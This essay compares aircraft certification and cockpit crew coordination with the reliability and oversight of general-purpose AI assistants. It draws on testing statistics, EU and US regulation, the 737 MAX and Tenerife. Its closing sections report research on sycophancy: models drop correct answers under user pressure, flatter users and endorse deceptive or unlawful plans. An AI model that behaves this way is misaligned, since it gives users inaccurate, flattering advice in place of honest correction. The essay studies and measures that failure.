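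The proof was 17 million lines long, according to "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026). Reading it at one line a second, without sleep, would take a person more than six months. Alpöge did not have to read it because it was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. "Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" (Michael Rubinstein, November 2026) reports further computer checks that confirmed it.

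The computer therefore did most of the judging of the output, the third kind of competence. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from its premises, but a person who knows both mathematics and Lean still has to confirm that the conclusion is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. This is a much smaller job than reading 17 million lines, but someone who knows no mathematics could not do it and would have to trust the people who did.

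A check like this needs a task with an exact definition of success, must be independent of the system that did the work, and must give its result before anyone relies on the answer. Few everyday tasks meet all these conditions, though some meet them in part. A programmer can run tests on code that an AI wrote, but the tests cover only the cases that someone thought of, and they are less independent if the same AI wrote them. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out whether a court decision exists, which would have saved the lawyers in *Mata*, but a lawyer has to judge whether the decision supports the argument.

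No such check exists for much of what people ask AI assistants. No program can confirm that a summary includes the point its reader most needed, or that a letter to a grieving friend has the right tone. Medical advice is harder still to check because patients often learn the right answer too late. The Bean study could score its participants only because doctors had written the scenarios and settled the answers beforehand.

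Developers can build partial checks for such cases. For example, software could direct everyone who reports a sudden, severe headache to emergency care, whatever the model recommends. This rule would work like a cockpit alarm, which detects a few dangerous errors without assessing the whole flight. The rule would not have helped the participant whom GPT-4o told to lie down, because that person never mentioned that the headache was sudden.

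### Help for people without qualifications

A medical chatbot can help someone who cannot get an appointment, or does not know whether to ask for one, much more than it can help a doctor, who can manage without it. Restricting AI assistants to competent people would take help away from those who need it most. Pilots need licences because their mistakes can kill passengers, whereas most people who misuse a chatbot mainly risk harming themselves.

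This is a good argument against requiring a licence. But the people who most need help may not benefit most from a particular tool, and the right comparison is with what they would have done without it. In the Bean study, people without a chatbot mostly used a search engine and a good public health website, and they did at least as well as those with one. A chatbot might do better in a country with no such website, or for someone who struggles to read one.

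Tools designed for a specific purpose have shown more promise. In a study by Cotte and colleagues, summarized by Xi (2026) for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, an AI platform that helps patients assess their own symptoms reduced their uncertainty and led them to use health services more appropriately.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of an AI agent that followed a structured plan, among 5,960 US adults preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient, and users of the agents more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. The study surveyed users immediately after the conversation, so it does not show whether their appointments went any better. The users also had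 a doctor to see, who could correct any mistakes.

A structured tool can make up for some of the competence that users lack. If the tool asks where the pain is and when it started, patients don't have to know that these details matter. Some general chatbots are also starting to compensate for what users lack. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, lets users upload their health records, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*. These records can fill in a patient's history, but they don't include symptoms that have just started.

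Passengers don't need to know anything about aircraft to benefit from flying, because they don't have to check the pilots' work. An assistant for unqualified people could work the same way if its maker or a clinician took responsibility for catching its mistakes. But it does not make sense to sell an assistant to people because they lack expertise and then rely on their expertise to keep it safe.

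### The EU's AI literacy duty

The EU has given companies some responsibility for their users' competence. Article 4 of its AI Act requires organizations that supply AI systems or use them professionally to ensure, as far as they can, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate the systems for them. The level required depends on people's knowledge and training, and on what they use the system for. The article began to apply on February 2, 2025.

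This duty is much looser than a type rating. The European Commission's guidance on the article does not require employers to test their staff or issue certificates. A company could meet the duty with a short course on how language models work and when they fail. The course would mostly help staff use the system better, but it cannot teach an accountant enough law to check an AI-drafted contract.

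In November 2025, the European Commission proposed ending companies' general obligation to improve their staff's AI literacy, so companies should check which rule is now in force. Under the proposal, the Commission and the member states would encourage companies to do so voluntarily. People who oversee high-risk systems would still have to be competent and trained.

Neither the original article nor the proposal covers people who use AI in their private lives. A company has to consider whether its employees understand the assistant that drafts their emails, but nobody has the same duty towards someone who asks a chatbot about a headache at home.

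## Certified aircraft and uncertified models

An airline captain does not have to check the aircraft's instruments the way a careful user has to check an AI assistant. Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four experienced pilots for *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, and the pilots were very confident in the aircraft's alerts. One said that if any reading were abnormal, "there would be a warning anyway". Another wondered how he would learn what an AI system could do, asking, "How does it tell how good it is?"

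Four pilots are too few to represent their profession, and people who trust alarms can become complacent. But pilots have good reason to trust theirs, because an aviation authority has approved them as part of the aircraft. A company that calls its AI assistant a copilot may benefit from similar trust, although no authority has approved its model in a comparable way.

### How an aircraft design gets approved

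An aviation authority approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. It approves software only as part of particular equipment on a particular type of aircraft.

The maker first defines what each system does and the conditions in which it must work. For example, an automatic landing system guides the aircraft onto the runway in crosswinds up to a stated limit. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the maker must show that such equipment works in all the conditions allowed by the flight manual, and in the turbulence, lightning and rain the aircraft can be expected to meet.

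Engineers then list how each function could fail and what the consequences would be. A landing system that disconnects with a loud warning at 3,000 feet gives the pilots slightly more work, but one that pushes the nose down at 50 feet could kill everyone aboard. The worse the effect of a failure, the rarer that failure has to be. The table shows the FAA's limits and the software level normally used for each.

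| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | B |
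| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A |

Engineers must show that catastrophic failures are sufficiently improbable. They must also show that the failure of any single part during a flight, however unlikely, would not cause a catastrophe.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough arithmetic. In the 1970s there were about four accidents per million flight hours worldwide, according to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*. If aircraft systems were involved in a tenth of them, that made four per 10 million hours, and regulators wanted fewer than one. The last step, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness, is to assume that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident and divide the target equally among them, which limits each to one per billion hours.

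Engineers can estimate how often a sensor will break, but software doesn't wear out. It fails because someone made a mistake in designing or writing it, and the mistake may have no effect until a rare combination of circumstances occurs. The rigor required in developing and checking software therefore depends on how severe the effects of a failure would be. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. It sets 71 objectives for Level A software, 26 for Level D and none for Level E.

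*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes traceability, the central discipline of DO-178C. At Level A, every system requirement must trace through more detailed software requirements to code and tests, and every piece of code must trace back to a requirement. Code that traces to no requirement counts against the maker even if it works correctly. The evidence must also pass review by someone who did not produce it.

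The approval applies to the design as the authority examined it. A maker who wants to change the design has to work out what the change affects and get approval for it. A similar rule covers software tools that makers use to produce or check certified software. If a tool's operating environment changes, Zietsman explains, the applicant has to show that the earlier approval still holds.

After approving an aircraft, authorities can also issue an airworthiness directive if an accident or routine inspection reveals an unsafe condition. The directive is a legally binding order to inspect, modify, or stop flying every affected aircraft.

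### What testing can show

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and one trial does not affect another. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs a run so long that a system with that failure rate would complete it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small values of *p*, this means that *n* has to be about 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

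To demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour, a tester needs three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to complete the test. If one failure occurred, the test would need about 4.7 billion hours in total.

The same formula applies to an AI assistant. If it answers 1,000 questions without an error, the tester can say only that the error rate is probably below 0.3%. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 answers are too few to show this. In a company whose staff ask 20,000 questions a day, an error rate just under 0.3% would mean almost 60 wrong answers a day. To show that fewer than one answer in a million is wrong, someone would have to check three million answers and find no errors.

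Even the modest claim depends on conditions that are hard to meet. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, notes that the trials must be independent and the system's configuration must stay the same. The test questions must also resemble the ones people will ask. A thousand correct answers to medical exam questions are weak evidence of how well a model will help patients who leave out half their symptoms, as the trial by Bean and colleagues showed.

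Software engineers knew long before AI copilots that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate. Butler and Finelli at NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability such software needs, because they would require far too much testing. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini (1993), similarly warned that the requirements for the most critical software are often at or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate. DO-178C offers no guidance on predicting software reliability from measures such as the number of defects found. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the explanation that the available methods did not give "results in which confidence can be placed".

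The FAA accepts that nobody can test a complex system in every possible state, so aviation relies on evidence about the design as well as on testing. Manufacturers have to show that their requirements are complete and correct, that the design meets them, and that a fault in one part will not spread to others.

Nobody tests Level A software for three billion hours, or claims to have measured its failure rate. Critics who want AI developers to prove by testing that their models err only once in a billion answers are asking for more than aircraft makers can provide. AI developers are at a disadvantage because they have much less design evidence than aircraft makers to supplement their tests.

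A second model used as a backup may catch some mistakes, but agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. If two models each gave a wrong answer 0.3% of the time, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only nine questions in a million. Butler and Finelli found no good grounds for assuming that separately written programs fail independently, and there is evidence against that assumption for AI. Tan cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that the models' errors were substantially correlated. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had made them.

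### What a general-purpose model lacks

Engineers analyze an aircraft system starting from its function, but a general-purpose AI model has no particular function. The uses Microsoft describes for its consumer Copilot include web research, poems, shopping, quizzes, editing images, sending email and managing files. Engineers cannot list everything that could go wrong when they do not know what the user will ask for, and the same assistant's errors can range from a weak rhyme to a wrong dose of medicine.

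A chatbot that accepts any text has open-ended operating conditions, and nobody can list all the variables that describe them. For machine learning in aircraft, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires applicants to define the operating conditions and show that their evidence covers all of them. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one approach EASA suggests, which is to divide the range of conditions into small boxes and check each one. This soon becomes difficult even when the variables are known. Three variables, such as height, speed and visibility, with ten ranges each, give 1,000 boxes, and ten variables give 10 billion.

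A model also lacks a specification in the aviation sense, a set of requirements precise enough for a tester to decide whether the system meets them. Microsoft explains that two people may disagree about how useful the same output is, and broadly takes good performance to mean that Copilot "performs as users expect". This is a reasonable goal for a writing assistant, but a user who expects the wrong thing could be satisfied with a wrong answer. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how their models should behave. These are closer to a specification, but they include many requirements, such as good judgement, that a test cannot settle.

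Even with a perfect specification, the developer could not trace a model's behaviour back to it line by line, because the model's answers depend on billions of numbers that come from training. No programmer chose any of them to meet a requirement. In a 2021 report that Zietsman quotes, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean write that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic."

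Most users also don't have a fixed version. Microsoft says that Copilot uses models from several developers, that the system chooses which one answers each request, and that the company changes the product regularly. If someone found Copilot reliable in March, that is evidence only about the system as it was in March. Companies that buy direct access to a model can often choose a dated version and keep it until the supplier withdraws it, which makes their own testing more useful. But the same version can still give different answers to the same question, because most assistants choose their words partly at random.

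Companies could avoid some of these problems with the same technology by building narrower tools. For example, a company could build a tool whose only function is to read the total from an invoice, using one version of a model and comparing each result with the sum of the items. Because the tool would have a bounded function, a clear specification and a fixed configuration, 10,000 correct results would be useful evidence about the next one. However, it would be a much less attractive product than a general-purpose assistant.

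### What exists at the end of 2026

No government issues anything like a type certificate for a general-purpose AI model, but several other arrangements are easy to mistake for approval.

The EU's AI Act comes closest in form to aircraft certification. Before selling a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to Medical Device Network, these include managing risks, using high-quality data, giving users clear information and providing for human oversight. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider does the assessment itself. The rules are stricter for products that already need an independent assessment under other EU laws, such as many medical devices, though the European Commission has proposed taking medical devices out of the high-risk category.

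The assessment covers a system with a stated purpose, so passing it for a recruitment tool provides no evidence about the quality of the same model's medical advice. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties to document them and, for the most powerful models, to assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't need permission before release. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

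Developers also test their own models. Microsoft has people attack Copilot before release to find weaknesses, and updates its tests each time the product changes. People score some of the results, and language models score others. OpenAI goes further in "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), which introduces safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. The company requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Other safety-critical industries also use safety cases, but there a regulator often has to accept the argument, whereas OpenAI decides for itself what counts as safe enough.

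US state laws make some of this work public. "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that California already requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York will require much the same from January 2027, but with a 72-hour deadline for reports. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). These laws mostly concern catastrophic risks, such as help with making weapons, so a developer could comply with all of them and still sell an assistant that regularly gets tax law wrong.

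The US government can also test models before release, under a voluntary framework that a June 2026 executive order called for. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare (October 2026) calls the result a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System" in the title of its analysis. Even if this is a licensing system, it is very different from aircraft certification, where the rules are public and applicants know what they have to prove. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A model that gets through this process has not alarmed the officials who looked at it, but it may still do its job poorly.

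### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators face the same technical problem, and they have moved slowly. In a September 2026 paper for its counterparts in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) divides AI in aviation into four levels:

- **Level 0:** the AI gathers or analyses information, with no link to a decision.
- **Level 1:** the AI assists a person, for example by analysing information or supporting a decision.
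- **Level 2:** the AI works with a person, and makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight.
- **Level 3:** the AI operates with little or no human intervention as events happen.

Microsoft uses the Copilot brand for products that would fall into three of EASA's levels. A chat in which Copilot suggests an answer resembles Level 1. Cowork, which carries out tasks for a user who approves sensitive actions, is closer to Level 2, and an Autopilot agent that works overnight is closer to Level 3. The comparison is loose because EASA had aircraft and air traffic control in mind. Regulators who distinguish between these arrangements can ask for different evidence about each, but customers see the same brand name on all of them.

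EASA has worked for years on the evidence needed to certify machine learning. In 2021 it finished a project with Daedalean on what it calls learning assurance, which AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021) described as crucial to certifying the first Level 1 applications. Learning assurance adds checks on the training data, the training process and the finished model to the usual software checks. The added checks are meant to supply the design evidence that traceability provides for ordinary code.

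On November 10, 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for AI. According to its consultation page, they are meant to implement the AI Act's high-risk requirements in aviation while keeping the current level of safety. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems at Levels 1 and 2. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes it as the first of two steps, with a second proposal to fit the general framework to each area of aviation. The first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leaves generative AI, the kind behind most AI copilots, for later. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that EASA also wants to encourage "controlled experimentation" in lower-risk areas.

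None of this was in force by September 2026. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Guidance on Level 3 existed only as a consultation paper, which EASA (2026) released in June. An industry standard for developing machine learning in aircraft, known as ED-324 in Europe, was still a draft, due to be completed in December.

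In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA plans to proceed in small steps, starting with lower-risk uses, and distinguishes AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning in use. The first kind can go through something like the normal approval process, because the aircraft will fly with the same model that the engineers tested. Calling AI a copilot makes it hard to follow another of the FAA's principles, which is to avoid personifying AI so that people treat it as a machine and responsibility stays with its designers and users.

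Regulators have so far accepted little that resembles an AI copilot. EASA's September paper describes companies already exploring AI to assist aircrew, but it names no approved system. That same month, developers at an EASA conference in Cologne showed a cockpit system that helps crews compare options, but it was there as one of ten finalists in a competition. The most similar approved equipment is perhaps ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems. Its designers used a computer to calculate the best advice for a huge number of possible encounters and stored that advice in tables. The tables don't change in flight, and engineers can inspect and test them.

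The obstacles are partly technical. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of methods for certifying machine learning, which concluded that no single one is enough at every level of risk. Mathematical proof, monitoring during operation and limits on the system's design each cover only some of what a regulator needs to know.

AI that helps engineers on the ground has an easier route, because EASA suggests that a tool may need no approval if someone fully and independently checks its output. Tan tried a version of this on part of an aircraft wing. An AI model wrote a program to generate the part's shape, which had to pass 23 automatic checks before anyone could use it. It passed them all at the first attempt. Established engineering software, not the AI, then calculated the stresses. Some of the results looked good, but the evidence for their accuracy fell short of a standard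 Tan had set beforehand, so they went to an engineer for judgement instead of counting as a pass. Tan designed and ran this small demonstration himself, but it shows how people can use an unapproved model in careful work, as long as they can define and check what they need from it.

The same principle could justify much ordinary use of AI assistants, because the model's reliability matters less if the user checks everything. But EASA's condition is full and independent verification, and EASA warns in its paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

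### Uses that need no proof

A defender of AI copilots could object that the comparison with a billion flight hours is unreasonable, because most people use an assistant for tasks like shortening an email or planning a holiday, where mistakes don't kill anyone. Aviation standards also require little proof for software that doesn't affect safety. DO-178C has no objectives for Level E software, and the FAA gives passenger entertainment as an example of equipment whose failure should have no effect on safety. An airline could let a chatbot recommend films on the seat-back screen without showing that its recommendations are good.

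This objection is right about most uses, so not every AI assistant should have to meet aviation's standards. It applies less easily to a general-purpose product. Even an aircraft's entertainment system must not be able to start a fire, give a passenger an electric shock or interfere with the equipment that flies the aircraft. Its maker qualifies for lighter requirements by showing that the system is isolated from safety-critical equipment.

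A general-purpose assistant usually has no such isolation. Someone who asks it for film recommendations can ask it about chest pain a minute later. A company can tell users in its terms not to rely on the answer, but that does not keep them safe, just as asking passengers not to touch a badly wired screen would not keep them safe. If the assistant is also connected to the user's email and files, it can carry out a bad suggestion itself.

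A better use of aviation's approach would be to grade tasks instead of models. A company might let its assistant draft internal notes freely, require a check on anything that goes to a customer, and block it from changing payments. The AI Act similarly attaches duties to the intended use. In its 2026 work on amending the Act, the Council of the EU treats "safety component" as decisive for classification, so whether AI in a product counts as high-risk can depend on what it does there. Grading works well as long as people keep to the graded tasks, which is hard to ensure with a product that accepts any request.

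### The Boeing 737 MAX

Certification can also fail. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. On October 29, 2018, one operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

Both accidents involved software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It was designed to push the nose down in certain conditions of manual flight when the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air was too steep. It took that angle from a single sensor. On both flights the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

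MCAS did roughly what its designers had specified. The main errors were in the safety analysis. Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem. This assumption made it acceptable to rely on one sensor. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the aircraft's movement without simulating the faulty sensor, which on the real flights also set off several confusing alerts. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing and did not fully understand how powerful the system had become during development.

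The first mandatory fix also failed. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add pilot instructions to the flight manual but let the aircraft keep flying. The Ethiopian crash followed four months later. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months, until Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once per event and never overpower the pilots.

These failures are a reason to distrust a certificate that depends on the maker's own assumptions, but a poor argument for abandoning certification. Investigators could find the mistaken classification because Boeing had been required to record it, and the FAA could ground every 737 MAX in the country until the company fixed the software. A user who gets a dangerous answer from an AI assistant can report it, but the developer usually hasn't published how serious it thought such an answer would be or how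 often it expected one.

The crashes also changed what US regulators expect. In 2020 Congress passed a law on aircraft certification that led the FAA to revise its guidance on safety analysis. If a design's safety depends on the crew noticing a failure and responding, the maker should now verify that the warning appears, that pilots will recognize it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. If they can't, the maker has to change the design or the task.

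AI companies make the same kind of assumption when they tell users to check the output. Under the FAA's approach, a company that relied on users to check would have to show that its actual users can spot the errors. The trial by Bean and colleagues suggests that many users could not spot errors in medical advice.

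## Crew coordination and what an AI assistant can do of it

Airlines rely on more than one person to spot errors. Crew resource management, which trains two pilots to work as a crew, arose because experienced crews were crashing aircraft that had little or nothing wrong with them.

### Tenerife

On March 27, 1977, two Boeing 747s were preparing to leave Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife in thick fog. The KLM aircraft stood at one end of the runway, ready for takeoff, while the Pan Am aircraft taxied along the runway towards it. Neither crew could see the other. The KLM captain was a senior instructor who had recently examined his first officer for the 747.

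The captain began to push the throttles forward. The first officer said they did not have clearance yet, and the captain stopped and told him to ask for it. The controller gave them a route to follow after takeoff, but not permission to take off. While the first officer was repeating the route back, the captain started the takeoff. The first officer ended his message with a phrase that could mean they were in position or already moving. The controller told them to wait, but the Pan Am crew spoke on the radio at the same moment, and interference drowned out much of both messages. The flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was clear of the runway, and the captain answered firmly that it was. The aircraft collided seconds later, and 583 people died.

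The junior crew members were reluctant to challenge their captain, as *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* notes, but both did speak up. The first officer objected once, and it worked, but he did not object again when the aircraft started moving. The flight engineer asked a question when he needed to say "stop".

In 1979, after Tenerife and several other accidents, NASA held a workshop for airlines on what it called cockpit resource management, and United Airlines started a training programme in 1981. Such courses teach junior pilots to state a concern plainly and repeat it, and captains to ask for concerns and answer them. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994) explains that the name later changed from "cockpit" to "crew" to include flight attendants and dispatchers. The training was voluntary at first, but the NTSB asked the FAA in 1990 to require it, and the FAA did so later in the decade.

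### What the NTSB found in 37 accidents

The NTSB's letter summarizes its study of 37 major US airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. Investigators identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's error. Slides by Sumwalt, an NTSB member, report that inadequate monitoring or challenging was a factor in 31 of the 37 accidents (84%), and that about three-quarters of these failures let through an error that helped cause the accident.

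The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, compared with about half of ordinary flights. Captains may take the controls more often when a flight looks difficult, so the NTSB also looked at the 15 accidents it thought were least likely to have been affected by such choices. The captain was flying in 13 of them. If captains and first officers had been equally likely to be flying, the captain would have been flying in 13 or more of the 15 less than once in 250 times by chance.

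The NTSB drew no conclusion from this figure alone. The crews made 51 bad tactical decisions, such as continuing an unstable approach, and nobody challenged 28 of them. Of those 28, 20 were failures to act. A first officer may worry that questioning such a decision will look like a challenge to the captain's authority. Knowing when to speak is also hard, because a captain who hasn't called a go-around yet may be about to.

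The authority gradient is the difference in standing between two crew members, which can stop the junior one from speaking up. It doesn't explain everything in the study. First officers made 54 of the 70 monitoring and challenging errors, according to the pages on *Errors made by captains and first officers in accident flights* (1994), but that is roughly what one would expect given how often they were monitoring, so the figures don't show that they were worse at it than captains. The gradient can also do harm when the junior pilot is flying. GAO's *Human Factors*, a 1997 report by the US Congress's audit office, describes a 1994 crash at Charlotte that killed 37 people, in which the first officer was flying and did not question a wrong order from the captain.

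The study cannot show how often challenges work, because flights on which the first officer speaks up and the captain listens do not usually end in accidents.

### Briefing, handover and read-back

Pilots brief each other so that both know what should happen and can notice when it doesn't. Some AI agents do part of this by writing out a plan and waiting for the user to approve it. An approach briefing also covers the go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. An agent's plan usually lists what the agent will do, but it may not specify what should make it stop.

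A better model for leaving an agent running overnight is the briefing that two pilots would hold before one of them goes to sleep. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes such a briefing for a proposed way of flying with only one pilot awake. The pilots review the state of the aircraft, the flight ahead, the procedures if something goes wrong, and the state they expect when the sleeping pilot returns. A user can already brief an agent on the same four points, but has to think to do it.

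An AI assistant that asks for permission before sending an email makes a clear handover for that one step, as pilots do when they hand over control aloud. Handing back a long task is harder. In Rutten and colleagues' simulator study, crews reported difficulty coming together again when something cut a rest period short, partly because the returning pilot had just woken up and partly because they had been away from the flight for so long. The researchers had not given the crews a briefing procedure, and a good one might have helped.

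In a read-back, the person who receives an instruction repeats it and the sender listens for mistakes. Many AI assistants restate a request before they start, which lets the user catch a misunderstanding such as the wrong file name. But a correct restatement doesn't guarantee that the assistant will follow it. Aviation also restricts how some words are used. Since the Tenerife collision, pilots and controllers have said "take-off" only when giving or cancelling permission to take off, and otherwise say "departure". AI assistants have no agreed vocabulary like this, so "clean up this folder" could mean sorting the files or deleting some of them.

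### Independent observation

A second pilot has a separate set of instruments and can notice when the two sets disagree. An AI assistant often has only what the user has told it. If it can search the web or open the original documents, it has a second source and may catch a date the user copied wrongly.

The user's own opinion can still affect the answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured this effect by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B". They took the lead of the model's own answer *a* over the suggested answer *b* as

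lead = log *p*(*a*) − log *p*(*b*)

where *p* is the probability the model gives each answer. If a model gives its own answer 80% and the suggested one 10%, the lead is the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.1. The "push" is the amount by which the claim reduces this lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

No claim made any model less likely to choose the answer that the claim named. Even the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which makes no recommendation, had at least half the effect of a professor's opinion. The models shifted more when the user insisted on an answer than when a professor stated one.

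Someone who wants an independent check from an AI assistant should ask the question before giving their own answer. A captain who wants a first officer's honest estimate of the fuel can do the same, but the first officer, unlike the assistant, can also look at the gauge.

### Challenge

A first officer whose warnings go unanswered can repeat them and finally take control. The main obstacle to anything similar in AI assistants is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy.

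Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight recent models in conversations with a user played by another AI model, which sends five messages and adapts them to the replies. In one conversation, the user is anxious about a performance review and presses the assistant to justify manipulating test data. A separate model reads the whole conversation and checks it against a set of rules. It records a failure if, for example, the assistant abandons a sound position under pressure, weighs the evidence unfairly or praises the user too much. Its scores agreed with human raters' scores about as well as the raters' scores agreed with each other.

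Across 390 conversations, the failure rate ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The most common failure was giving in to pressure, which happened in a third of the conversations on average. 94% of the failures came after the first reply. The models often started with a sound answer and then gave it up, whereas a well-trained first officer becomes more insistent when a captain ignores a warning.

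The researchers then changed the standing instructions. One version told the models to put accuracy first. Another, which they tried on four of the models, also asked for proportionate warmth. They used a separate set of 110 conversations to measure whether replies ignored or misrepresented what users had shared about their feelings, or overrode users' choices.

| Model and type of failure | Usual instructions | Accuracy first | Accuracy and warmth |
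|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold or dismissive | 5.5% | 41.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, cold or dismissive | 0.9% | 15.5% | 0.9% or less |

So instructions can make a large difference, and a company that sells an AI copilot could write them for its customers. But Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted the last version of the instructions until it did well on their own rules, so it may do less well elsewhere. These also aren't everyday failure rates, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and generally kept one that had defeated another model. None of the models refused to change position when the user gave good evidence, which matters as much as resisting pressure.

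Simpler tests produce lower figures. In *SycEval*, a 2025 study of medical and mathematical questions, models changed a right answer to a wrong one after a user disagreed in 14.7% of cases, according to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026). The study's often-cited sycophancy rate of 58.2% counts every change of answer after a user disagreed, including changes from wrong to right. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), DeepSeek without step-by-step reasoning had the highest rate of changing right answers to wrong ones in response to a user's false belief, at 12.1%. Reasoning lowered this rate for DeepSeek and Doubao but raised it for Qwen.

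*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. Every model gave more reasons for what the user was already inclined to do than against it, and there was no significant trend by release date. Some of the users' plans may have been good, but the balance of reasons is unlikely to have favoured the user's side as consistently as all 102 models did.

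These tests also leave out errors of omission, the kind that first officers in the NTSB study most often let pass. The tests measure how a model responds to a user's claims. An assistant that resists a false claim about a contract may still fail to mention that the user forgot to set a deadline.

### Why first officers and AI models give way

A silent first officer and a sycophantic AI model both leave an error uncorrected, but for different reasons. The first officer may see the problem and keep quiet out of respect, fear for their career or doubt about when to speak. The model agrees largely because of how developers train it.

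Yao and colleagues tested small open models at several stages of training. After a model answered correctly, they replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason. Models trained only to predict text mostly kept their answers, while those also trained as assistants gave up more of them. Most of the finished models abandoned over half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user named a different answer, several models switched to it almost every time, however firmly they had held their own.

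Many researchers attribute this behaviour to the stage of training in which models learn to produce the answers people prefer. In this study, it was already present after an earlier stage, in which models learn from example conversations. The later stage increased it in one family of models and reduced it in another. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, and answered without reasoning first, so the figures may not apply to current products.

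People's preferences probably help sycophancy persist. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when those actions involved deception or breaking the law. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes research in which people rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. A captain might also enjoy flying with someone who always agrees, but the airline assigns crews and has good reasons to want disagreement.

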